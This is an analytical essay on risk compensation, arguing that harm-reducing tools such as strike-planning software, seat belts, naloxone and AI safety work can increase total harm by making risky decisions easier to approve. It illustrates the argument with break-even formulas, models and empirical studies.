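# When tools that reduce harm make harmful decisions easier to approve

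## How a safer decision can lead to more harm

Armed forces, courts, banks and AI companies use tools that estimate beforehand the harm their decisions could cause and help to reduce it. Such tools can also make harmful decisions easier to approve. In early 2003, as US planners prepared for a possible war in Iraq, the Air Force had a new computer program nicknamed Bugsplat. With the older method, planners drew a circle around a target and checked which civilians might be inside it. Bugsplat modelled the irregular area that a particular bomb would damage when dropped from a particular aircraft at a given altitude, so planners could try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or another angle of attack. According to The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003), Air Force officials said the program would let commanders fine-tune attacks, and in some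 instances could embolden them to order bigger bombs than they would have chosen with cruder methods.

That was a forecast, since nobody had yet used the program for actual targeting, but it describes the problem well. Better information about the damage can reduce the harm from a given strike, but it can also make a strike that a commander would otherwise have ruled out look acceptable. Whether civilians end up better off depends on which effect is larger.

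A *harm-reducing tool* is a system that estimates the harm of a proposed decision, lowers it, or both. Before an air strike, US military staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects. The estimate helps them choose the weapon, fuse, attack angle and time of day, according to a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Before deciding at a bail hearing whether to release or jail a defendant, a judge may see a risk score, which predicts how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. A lender uses a similar score for the chance of default to decide who gets a loan. An AI company adds safeguards to a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

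Each setting has an *approval threshold*, the level of expected harm above which someone refuses the decision or sends it to a more senior person. The ICRC casebook notes that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise every strike in Iraq that was estimated to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. *Harm per decision* is the average harm an approved decision causes. *Total harm* is harm per decision multiplied by the number of decisions approved. A supplier can measure harm per decision in a trial, but total harm also depends on what users do once they have the tool.

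### The break-even rule

Suppose that approvers accept N decisions a year and that each does harm h on average, so total harm is h × N. A tool then cuts harm per decision by a share r, while the number of approved decisions grows by a factor g. The new total is

(1 − r) × h × g × N

and this exceeds the old total whenever g is larger than 1/(1 − r). A doubling of approvals undoes a cut of 50%, and a tenfold increase undoes a cut of 90%. Weak tools are the fragile ones. A rise in approvals of about 11% wipes out a cut of 10%, and a rise that small could easily pass for ordinary variation from one year to the next.

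Growth in approvals below the break-even point still cancels some of the harm reduction. The *offset* is the share of a tool's expected harm reduction lost to changed behaviour. In the same symbols, it equals (1 − r)(g − 1)/r. If a tool halves harm per decision and approvals rise by half, total harm falls by 25% instead of the 50% the supplier promised, so the offset is 50%. An offset above 100% means total harm has gone up.

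Around 1990 many surgeons switched to laparoscopic or "keyhole" removal of the gallbladder, which needs only small cuts. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) used discharge records from all 54 acute care hospitals in the state. Deaths per operation, counting open and keyhole surgery together, fell by a third, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992. Over roughly the same years, the age-adjusted rate of operations rose by 28%. The total number of deaths did not change significantly, which the paper attributes to the extra operations.

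However, operations would have had to grow by 50% to cancel a one-third cut in the death rate per operation. Growth of 28% should have left deaths about 15% lower, a fall that is easy to miss when fewer than one operation in a hundred ends in death. The adjusted rate also leaves out growth in the state's population, which would have added more operations. The extra operations therefore probably offset somewhat more than half of the gain and, given these data, may have offset all of it.

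The Maryland patients also show that the rule has a limit, because new decisions can change the average harm per decision. Patients who had keyhole surgery tended to be younger than those who had open surgery, and fewer had an acutely inflamed gallbladder. Some of the fall in deaths per operation may therefore reflect healthier patients rather than a safer procedure. New decisions can also raise the average. Suppose 100 strikes are each expected to kill one civilian. A tool halves the expected toll to 50, but commanders who trust it then approve 20 more strikes that they would once have refused, each expected to kill three. The number of strikes has grown by only a fifth, far short of doubling, but total expected deaths have risen from 100 to 110.

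The rule still holds if r is measured over everything approved after the tool arrives. In the example, 110 deaths over 120 strikes is a cut of about 8% in deaths per strike, which growth of about 9% in the number of strikes cancels. A reviewer who takes r from a trial on a fixed set of old decisions will get 50% and conclude that the number of strikes could grow a lot before total deaths rose.

### Four routes to easier approval

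Approvals can rise for several reasons after a tool arrives, and the same rise may be harmless or alarming depending on the reason.

The simplest way these tools make a strike easier to approve is by actually lowering its expected harm. A strike that would have exceeded the threshold for approval with one bomb falls below the same threshold with a smaller bomb, or with a fuse that lets the bomb penetrate before it explodes.

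The estimate may also be too low. The approver still sees a number under the limit, and the error shows only if somebody later counts the harm. *Calibration* is how closely predicted harm matches the harm later observed. Poor calibration does most damage when a tool lowers estimated harm more than true harm. Suppose it lowers true harm per approval from 10 to 8 and the estimate from 10 to 4. Approvers will act as though harm had fallen by 60%, but a 25% increase in approvals is enough to cancel the real reduction. *Automation bias* makes such errors harder to catch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

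A low estimate of harm also makes it easier for an approver to defend a decision that ends badly to investigators. Brig. Gen. Charles Dunlap, then the senior Air Force lawyer at Langley Air Force Base, told The Seattle Times that commanders who deviate from tools like Bugsplat "will need to be able to explain themselves later on". Dunlap thought this improved accountability, because the tools leave a record of the options a commander had. That is fair, but the same record makes it safer for a commander's career to agree with the tool.

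*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when a risky decision made against the algorithm's safe recommendation turns out badly. A doctor with these preferences orders a test the algorithm recommends, for fear of missing a diagnosis against its advice, and may feel more justified in skipping a test when the algorithm agrees. Recommendations can therefore deter risky decisions as well as encourage them. A judge becomes reluctant to release a defendant when the algorithm recommends jail, and the tool adds risky approvals only where it tends to recommend them.

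It is less clear how much protection approvers get. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl which implies that people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. It also notes that professionals who use such systems often face harsher judgement, especially when they make mistakes. Some of the effect may occur even when nobody else is judging the approver. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that software for decisions that can harm people may create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and their own actions. These effects differ from automation bias, which is a sincere mistake about the facts, because an approver who wants cover may sign despite doubting the number.

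Finally, tools make decisions faster, so people make more of them. Bugsplat took five to ten minutes to run, while the fuller review at the Joint Warfighting Analysis Center, the Virginia unit that developed the program, took at least four hours. A team that could do two of the fuller reviews in an eight-hour day could run Bugsplat about fifty times or more. If review time limits the number of strikes, total harm can rise even when harm per strike and the threshold stay the same. The time saved matters much less if the limit is aircraft or known targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, reports that militaries are integrating AI into every stage of targeting to try to speed it up.

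### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Writers on this subject often reach for one of two terms from economics, and neither covers all four routes.

*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the cost. The term began as insurers' jargon in the nineteenth century. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) shows that people used it loosely, some for burning down one's own property to collect the insurance money and others for mere carelessness. Economists narrowed it to undetected changes in behaviour that the insurance itself causes or makes worse. For example, an owner might skip an expensive fire protection system because the building is insured.

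Kenneth Arrow explained why insurers cannot get rid of moral hazard in his 1963 article "Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care". Ideally, policyholders would have no control over the insured event, but carelessness affects the chance of a fire, and the cost of an illness depends partly on the choice of doctor and the patient's willingness to use medical services. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that using more care under insurance is "rational economic behavior", as quoted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. Everyone else who buys the insurance shares the cost of one person's extra care, so even an honest person has little reason to use less.

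Of the four routes, cover against blame is the closest to moral hazard. The tool protects the approver's reputation as insurance would, so the approver has less reason to be careful. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer agrees to bear the loss and charges for it, whereas people who live near a target have neither agreed to bear the harm nor set a price for it.

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because something has become safer, which offsets some, all or more than all of the gain. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seat belts encourage more reckless driving. He says in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that critics dispute the size of such responses, not the basic theory. The example involves no insurer, since the driver who speeds up also runs the risk of a crash. The term fits cases where expected harm really is lower. It also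 describes approvers who trust an estimate that is too low, although part of the safety they are responding to does not exist.

Neither term describes the effect of a faster tool. Staff can make more decisions because each one takes less time, without accepting more risk in any of them or gaining new protection from the consequences.

People do not always respond in these ways. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) cites the RAND Corporation's Health Insurance Experiment, in which making people pay more of their own health care costs did not change their rates of smoking or obesity.

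### When more approvals are the right response

A tool can lead to more approvals without having failed. Braynen compares an insured person to someone who handles a sturdy object less carefully than a fragile one, which is a natural reaction. Justice may even require the extra risk. If parents in low-income families enrol their children in school sports only when they have medical insurance, and every child is entitled to take part, then the insurance exposes those children to more risk but also gives them something they were owed.

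The same holds for a harm-reducing tool if the estimate is right and counts every harm. An approver should say yes once a decision's expected harm drops below its expected benefit. The resulting expansion could be justified even if total harm rose. If Maryland's surgeons had operated on so many more people that deaths went up, the additional patients might still have been right to accept a small risk to be rid of their gallstones. Reynolds similarly argues in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation* that doing less to cut emissions in response to large-scale technical interventions in the climate could still leave people and the environment better off.

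Expansion is unjustified when the estimate is wrong, because approvers accept decisions they would have refused had they known the true harm. The error can come from an omission as well as a miscalculation. For example, a model can predict a blast correctly but leave out what happens to a neighbourhood after the blast cuts off its water.

Approving more actions also needs a separate justification when other people bear the harm. A surgical patient gets both the benefit and the risk of an operation, but when a commander orders a strike, the commander gets the destroyed target and nearby civilians bear the risk. Braynen argues that shifting the harms of an action onto someone else always requires a moral justification, which may or may not exist. In insurance, part of the justification is that the insurer accepted the risk voluntarily. Civilians near a target did not, and neither did the victims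 of a fraud committed with the help of an AI model. Some additional approvals may still be justified, but the approver's own judgement that the trade is worthwhile is not enough to justify them. Without a further justification, approving more actions is wrong even if the risk estimate is perfect.

The last fault is that the threshold itself can drift. After a year of strikes with estimates just under the limit, a figure just over it may stop looking like a reason to refuse. Approvers then accept a level of harm they used to reject, although nobody has decided that it is acceptable. One rough check is to give them a case they once turned down, with the original estimate but different identifying details. If they approve it now, and nothing else about the situation has changed, the threshold has moved. If they turn it down again, the growth in approvals probably comes from lower estimates or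 more cases.

A tool with one of these faults may or may not be worth using. Writing about climate policy, Jebari and colleagues argue that proof of moral hazard doesn't settle whether to use an intervention, because the response to it only sometimes defeats its whole purpose, and policymakers can add measures to contain that response. For example, a strike-planning tool could come with a ceiling on total expected casualties, and that version should be judged separately from one without a ceiling.

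## Predicting how far decision makers will respond

The break-even rule gives the growth in approvals that would cancel a tool's benefit. Judging a tool in advance also requires a forecast of how much approvals will actually grow. That depends largely on how many proposals approvers now refuse because of the harm, and on what they would gain by accepting them. Two simple models describe this relationship exactly, and studies of drivers and opioid users give some idea of how large the response is in practice.

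### A model with an approval threshold

Suppose an approver receives 100 proposals a year, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each would do the same expected harm, h, measured in the same units as the benefit. The approver accepts a proposal when its benefit exceeds h, so each proposal's approval threshold, the level that harm must stay below, equals its benefit. If h is 8, only the 20 proposals worth more than 8 pass. In general, the approver accepts 10(10 − h) proposals, and total expected harm is 10h(10 − h). The benefit of an accepted proposal exceeds its expected harm by (10 − h)/2 on average, so the total net benefit is 5(10 − h)².

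| Harm per decision (h) | Approvals | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 125 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 180 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 405 |

Total harm peaks at h = 5. A tool that cuts harm per decision from 8 to 4 triples approvals, from 20 to 60, and raises total harm from 160 to 240. That is an offset of 200%. Yet net benefit rises from 20 to 180, because the 40 new proposals are each worth between 4 and 8 and do only 4 in harm. If the next version halves harm per decision again, from 4 to 2, total harm falls to 160, since approvals grow only from 60 to 80. Starting from 8, a tool must remove more than three quarters of the harm per decision before total harm drops below its original level.

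Now suppose the tool lowers estimated harm from 8 to 4 while true harm stays at 8. The approver accepts the same 60 proposals. They bring benefits of 420 and do harm of 480, so the net benefit is −60.

In general, total harm rises when a 1% fall in harm per decision raises approvals by more than 1%. In this model, a 1% fall raises approvals by h/(10 − h)%, which is 4% at h = 8, 1% at h = 5 and 0.25% at h = 2. The difference comes from the number of proposals already approved. A 1% fall adds 0.8 of a proposal to the 20 already approved at h = 8, and 0.2 to the 80 already approved at h = 2. Offsets are therefore likely to be largest where approvers refuse most proposals.

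So far the approver has been careful, counting all of the harm. An approver who counts only half of it, as people may do when strangers bear the harm, already accepts 60 proposals at h = 8. These cause 480 units of harm, three times as much as under the careful approver. When the tool cuts h to 4, the careless approver's acceptances rise only to 80 and total harm falls to 320, because this approver had already accepted most of the proposals that the tool could make acceptable. A small offset therefore doesn't show that an approval process is good, and a large one can occur because approvers previously had good reason to reject proposals.

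An organisation that keeps records can make a rough forecast before it adopts a tool. Staff take the harm estimates from last year's proposals, reduce each by the percentage the tool is expected to cut, and count how many of the refused proposals would have passed. If 200 proposals passed and another 60 would have passed with their harm halved, approvals would grow by 30%, but they would have to double to cancel a 50% cut in harm per proposal. The newly accepted proposals may well be more harmful than average, so staff should add up their estimated harm as well as counting them. The forecast will still be too low if people had stopped submitting proposals they expected to be refused.

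### A model with a choice of how far to go

Many decisions are matters of degree. A driver chooses a speed, and a company chooses how powerful a system to release and to how many people. The economist Philip Trammell models such choices, using an AI lab that might cause a catastrophe as his running example.

In the model, S is the amount of safety work behind the system, and C is how capable the system is or how widely the lab deploys it. C is scaled so that each extra unit adds one unit to the lab's payoff if there is no catastrophe. The lab's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, so k is the value of surviving without the system. Ordinarily, k is positive because life without the system is better than the catastrophe.

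The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain when C is zero and becomes less likely as C grows, but more safety work slows the decline. If C and S both double, the probability stays the same.

The lab picks C to maximise its expected payoff, e^(−C/S) × (C + k). A small increase in C raises the payoff from surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops when the two are equal, which gives

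C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)).

With k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the risk of catastrophe is 39%. If outside researchers double S to 4, the lab moves to C = 3 and the risk rises to 53%. The risk would have fallen to 22% had the lab stayed at C = 1, so the offset is almost 180%. The lab prefers this outcome because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but people who share the risk and none of the payoff are worse off.

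The response is so strong because k is positive. When S doubles, the lab wants C + k to double too. Since k is fixed, C has to more than double, so use of the system grows by more than safety improves. If k were zero, C would exactly double and survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. In this version of the model, safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the lab would rather risk catastrophe than live without the system.

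That result depends on a larger C always bringing more gains, but in practice the gains run out. The next table keeps k = 1 and compares a lab that can raise C without limit with one that gains nothing beyond C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C capped at 3 | Survival with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
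| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |

With the cap, survival follows a U-shaped curve as S increases. When S is 1 or less, the system is too dangerous to use, so nobody is harmed. Between 1 and 4, use grows faster than safety, so survival falls. Above 4, the lab already has everything it wants from the system, so all further safety work raises survival. Survival is 0.61 when S is 2, and after falling it doesn't return to that level until S has tripled to 6.

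Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly. In the model, benefits stop abruptly, but real benefits taper off, so compensation should fade gradually too.

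Mistaken beliefs about safety can do more damage than correct ones. If S stays at 2 but the lab believes it has risen to 4, the lab moves to C = 3 and survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22. The opposite mistake protects people. If S rises to 4 but the lab still believes it is 2, C stays at 1 and survival increases to 0.78.

Misjudging S by a constant factor affects the response less than misjudging how much S has improved. A lab that always believes S is twice its true value takes too much risk from the start, and its survival falls from 0.22 to 0.17 when S rises from 2 to 4. If a lab judges S correctly at 2 but mistakes the doubling for a quadrupling, its survival falls from 0.61 to 0.17. A reviewer should therefore check both whether an estimate is accurate and whether a new tool changes the size of its error.

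Trammell does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI or in any other field. The model has a single lab that responds immediately. Competition between developers may strengthen compensation, but developers who show little restraint today have little left to give up. The model is useful for identifying what to look for, and the closest thing to a test comes from cars.

### Seat belts and airbags

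In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman's 1975 study used national figures over time to estimate the death rate without the rules, and found that the rules had made no difference, which amounts to an offset of about 100%. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), Peltzman found fewer deaths among people in cars and more among pedestrians and motorcyclists, a pattern that more reckless driving would produce.

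The result has not held up well. Early critics reported that the regulations did appear to save lives once the analysis accounted for motorcycles and dropped some distorting measures. Peltzman later told Chicago Booth Review that the study was "a primitive piece of work", and that an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it.

Compulsory seat belt laws offered a better test, because US states adopted them at different times from December 1984 onwards. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav followed the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so in a simple comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths, even among car occupants. Cohen and Einav therefore relied on the changes in belt use that the laws caused, and found that a 1% increase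 in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13%.

The study tested for risk compensation by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who are endangered by careless drivers but not protected by a driver's belt. Belt use had no statistically significant effect on these deaths, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of nearly 2% for every 10% increase in belt use. But about seven times as many people died inside vehicles as outside them, so even a rise of that size would have offset only around a fifth of the lives saved among occupants.

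The same paper includes a comparison that seems to show a much larger offset. The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68% to 90%, but Cohen and Einav's estimates imply 1,500 to 3,000, roughly half to three quarters fewer. Careless driving could explain the gap, but so could an overly optimistic forecast, and the deaths outside cars give little support to careless driving. The same ambiguity arises whenever someone measures an offset against the supplier's own forecast.

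Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and in most versions of the analysis deaths outside cars did not change. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose significantly in three out of four versions after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement. Drivers may therefore compensate slightly, but by far less than the full offset reported in 1975.

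Because studies of whole states cannot show which drivers have the safer cars, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy cars with either device, and the model accounted for this. The researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

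The evidence is too weak to support that inference. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injuries or worse. Government engineers expected early airbags to prevent about 20% of injuries, which would be at most three of those accidents, too few to detect reliably. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so if drivers had offset the protection by driving faster, collisions should have increased. The study found no significant increase, though it had no data on speed.

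### Motor racing

Racing removes many of the differences in weather, roads and drivers that make road statistics hard to interpret. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the main American stock car series, to compare the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) quotes their main estimate that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Accidents became more common, but total injuries still fell. If 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, the extra accidents offset 18% of the safety gain.

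A later estimate is higher. Andrew Maness studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% gain in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex-Drugs-Economics (2014). On the same assumption, that is an offset of up to 34%. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports an even larger offset of about 100% in Formula One between 1963 and 1973, with safety changes leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged.

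Trammell's model suggests that racers respond more than commuters because racers are far below the cap on useful speed, while commuters are close to it. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, and danger is one of the few things holding the driver back. A commuter who goes faster saves a few minutes at most, and traffic and speed limits restrain the commuter whether or not the car has airbags.

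The NASCAR offsets also cover only the people inside the cars. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) examined a rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but there were more accidents per race and the risk to spectators and pit crews increased. A driver's restraint doesn't protect someone standing beside the track, so the extra accidents only add to that person's risk. A reviewer who adds up harm over everyone would record a success and miss the increased danger to spectators and pit crews.

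### Overdose reversal

The drug naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if given quickly. In the 2010s US states passed laws that made it easier to obtain, and some legislators worried that people would take more opioids if they knew they could be rescued. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, tested this by comparing urban areas before and after their states' laws took effect, with states that had not yet changed their laws as a control. Opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15% and opioid-related thefts by 30%. Deaths did not fall on average, and in the Midwest they rose by 14%.

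The authors called this moral hazard. Risk compensation is the better term, since the people taking opioids bear the risk of dying from them. But the authors could not separate two effects in the figures. Some people may use more opioids because an overdose has become less deadly. Others survive an overdose that would have killed them, which is the purpose of naloxone, and go on using. Their later overdoses and thefts add to the totals even if no one has become more reckless.

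*Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018), an article in Health Affairs, argued that weak measures and confounding had made Doleac and Mukherjee's results misleading. Jan Greene, a health care writer, reported the objection that people given naloxone are supposed to go to the emergency room, so visits should rise if the drug works. Emergency visits were also rising because Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was expanding. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their work and stood by their conclusions. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), keeps the findings on visits, theft and deaths but adds that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

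Alexeev (2026) raised a more serious challenge after trying to repeat the analysis. *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* reported that the original paper had some of the laws' dates wrong, used internet search data whose origin could not be verified, and drew invalid statistical inferences. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found that the laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that fifteen states lacked hospital data for some quarters, and that Alexeev could not reproduce the theft figures from the public records.

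If a rescue drug becomes widely available and deaths do not fall, people may have fully compensated by taking more risks, or the drug may not have reached enough people. Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, found support for the second explanation. Until 2016, most users had to draw naloxone into a syringe and inject it. In that period, laws allowing pharmacists to supply it directly raised pharmacy dispensing by only 1.41 claims per 100,000 residents and had no detectable effect on deaths. After Narcan, a ready-to-use nasal spray, went on sale, dispensing in the same states rose by a further 9.20 claims per 100,000, and deaths from opioids other than synthetic ones such as fentanyl fell significantly.

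Pharmacy claims don't include the kits that community groups hand out. Doleac and Mukherjee noted that one Baltimore programme went from distributing about 500 kits a year to 2,515 in 2015. Even so, the fall in deaths after the spray arrived is hard to reconcile with an offset of 100%. If users had been cancelling out the whole benefit of naloxone, supplying more of it should not have saved lives.

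Opioid users also have a reason to avoid being rescued, because naloxone brings on sudden and very unpleasant withdrawal. Seat belts have no comparable drawback in a crash. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* finds no clear evidence of risk compensation in studies of people who use heroin, and gives aversion to withdrawal as a likely reason. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a study based on ten interviews, participants tended to be more cautious when naloxone was available. The study is too small to establish how users in general behave, but the mechanism is plausible.

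### A checklist for predicting the offset

The models and evidence suggest the following questions for a reviewer. The first four are the best supported, and the later ones rest on theory or on one or two examples.

- Is expected harm the main reason for refusals today? If approvers turn down many proposals because of the harm and would otherwise want them, expect a large offset. If they refuse few, or refuse for other reasons such as cost or lack of legal authority, expect a small one.

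- How much more could people do? A shortage of staff, equipment or suitable cases limits the response in the same way as the cap in Trammell's model. If the tool also removes that shortage, for instance by speeding up reviews, the limit no longer protects anyone.

- How much do users gain from going further? Racing drivers win races by taking risks and seem to give back more of their safety than ordinary drivers do. An agency under pressure to hit more targets, or a company trying to release a product before a rival, is closer to the racing driver.

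- Does the estimate improve more than the real harm? People respond to the safety they believe in, so poor calibration of this kind enlarges the offset.

- Which decisions does the tool make safer? If it mainly reduces harm in cases that approvers would have accepted anyway, it unlocks little. In the threshold model, a tool that halved the harm of only the 20 proposals already approved at h = 8 would cut total harm from 160 to 80. A tool that works best on cases just beyond the threshold does the reverse.

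- Do users notice the improvement? Farnam Street's *When Safety Proves Dangerous* advises making safety changes as inconspicuous as possible, since people do not compensate for what they have not noticed. That may work for a padded dashboard. It is no help with a harm estimate, which does its job only if the approver reads it.

- Does using the protection cost the user anything? Withdrawal gives opioid users a reason to avoid needing naloxone. An approver who must write a full report each time a safeguard prevents an accident has a similar, if milder, reason to be careful.

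- Who bears the remaining harm, and does the tool protect them? An approver who gives outsiders little weight may show a small offset because there was little restraint to lose. Outsiders whom the tool does not protect, like the pit crews, can be worse off even when the total falls, so the forecast needs a separate line for them.

- Will anyone tighten the rules at the same time? Farnam Street reports that deaths from tackling in American football rose for some years after helmets came in, because players became more willing to strike with the head, and that new tackling standards reversed this.

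- How long have users had to adapt? Drivers need time to learn that a car is safer, and an organisation needs time to change its plans. A trial of a few weeks may end before the response begins, so a small offset in the first months is weak evidence about the third year.

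## Checking what an estimate leaves out: civilian harm from air strikes

A forecast that starts from past harm estimates will miss whatever those estimates leave out. For example, the US military's method for estimating civilian harm from air strikes models blast and flying fragments in great detail, but it does not model target misidentification, the error behind most of the recorded incidents. Part of the military's doctrine for the method is public, and a law professor has reported what went wrong in operations that followed it.

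### From target to casualty estimate

The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which later editions have replaced. The analyst who prepares the estimate first confirms that someone else has positively identified the target, which means establishing with reasonable certainty that it is a legitimate military target. If nobody has, the process stops.

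Staff also check the no-strike list, a catalogue of hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and other protected sites. They search images of the area for sites missing from the list. If the images are more than 90 days old, the analyst has to tell the commander about the added risk.

Staff next draw a hazard area around the target. Its radius depends on the weapon and includes an allowance for aiming error. If staff find no civilian buildings or gathering places inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the method supports the strike. If they find any, they move up a level and consider a more restricted form of attack. For precision-guided weapons, the five levels work roughly as follows.

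| Level | What staff assume | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target building | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze |
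| 5 | Civilians remain at risk despite these changes | A strike whose casualty estimate is within the limit set for the operation |

Planners can also change the direction of attack, move the aim point, or wait until fewer people are nearby. Some changes shift harm from one group to another. For example, a fuze that detonates the bomb in the air spares buildings from blast but puts people outdoors at greater risk from fragments. Moving the aim point can protect a neighbouring house, but according to the manual, it sometimes also allows planners to use a larger warhead. Air Force officials made a similar prediction about Bugsplat in 2003.

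Staff estimate casualties only when the earlier levels have failed to produce a "low" result, or when the target itself requires it, for example because civilians also use the building. The worksheet multiplies four numbers:

floor area × share of the building affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

Suppose a two-storey house measures 30 by 25 feet, which gives 1,500 square feet of floor, and a quarter of that, 375 square feet, lies inside the hazard area. If the population table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, three people are at risk. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the type of site, the weapon and the fuze, so the estimate is either 3 or 0.75 casualties. Where staff have current intelligence about who is in the house, they use it instead of the table. The manual warns them never to present the result as a precise count.

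A "low" result still leaves some chance that people will be hurt. At the first three levels, the weapon must have less than a 10% chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing in the open. In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, describes the procedure's aim more broadly, as keeping the probability of collateral damage from any pre-planned operation below 10%.

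The two standards differ because the manual's threshold applies to a single exposed person. If ten people each had an independent 5% chance of serious injury, each person's risk would meet the manual's standard, but the chance that at least one of them would be seriously injured would be about 40%.

The fourth level instead uses blast damage of less than 1% to nearby civilian structures as its measure. It assumes that civilians are indoors and that collapsing buildings are the main danger to them. According to the manual, the effects of debris thrown out by the blast have not been characterised, even though field experience has shown such debris to be a significant hazard.

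### Where the estimate enters the law

The rule of proportionality in the law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Before applying this rule, an attacker must take every feasible precaution, as writers with military experience explain in Just Security, an online journal. The attacker verifies the target, considers whether other targets, weapons or tactics would achieve the same result with less harm, and gives a warning if circumstances allow.

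After these precautions, the commander weighs the casualty estimate against the military advantage of the strike. The estimate also determines how senior the approver must be, under the non-combatant cutoff value or whatever limit has replaced it. The method does not measure military advantage or define how much advantage would justify a given number of deaths, so the commander has to judge whether, for example, three expected deaths are excessive for a particular target.

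The law assesses a commander's decision to strike by what the commander knew or should have known beforehand, so a strike can kill far more people than expected and still be lawful. This is a reasonable standard for individual blame, since nobody can act on information that was unavailable. But an error in the estimate carries over into the legal test. If the estimate is two deaths when an accurate estimate would be twenty, the commander weighs two deaths against the military advantage. Legal approval therefore does not show that the estimate was accurate.

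### Why civilians die when the method is followed

Fewer than 1% of the pre-planned operations that followed the method caused civilian casualties, according to McNeal's paper, which drew on interviews, training materials, policy documents and leaked records. Its figures cover operations under US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East and Afghanistan. Opinio Juris' *Greg McNeal on Collateral Damage and Targeted Killing* (2011) announced the paper in November 2011, so the figures predate the air campaign against Islamic State.

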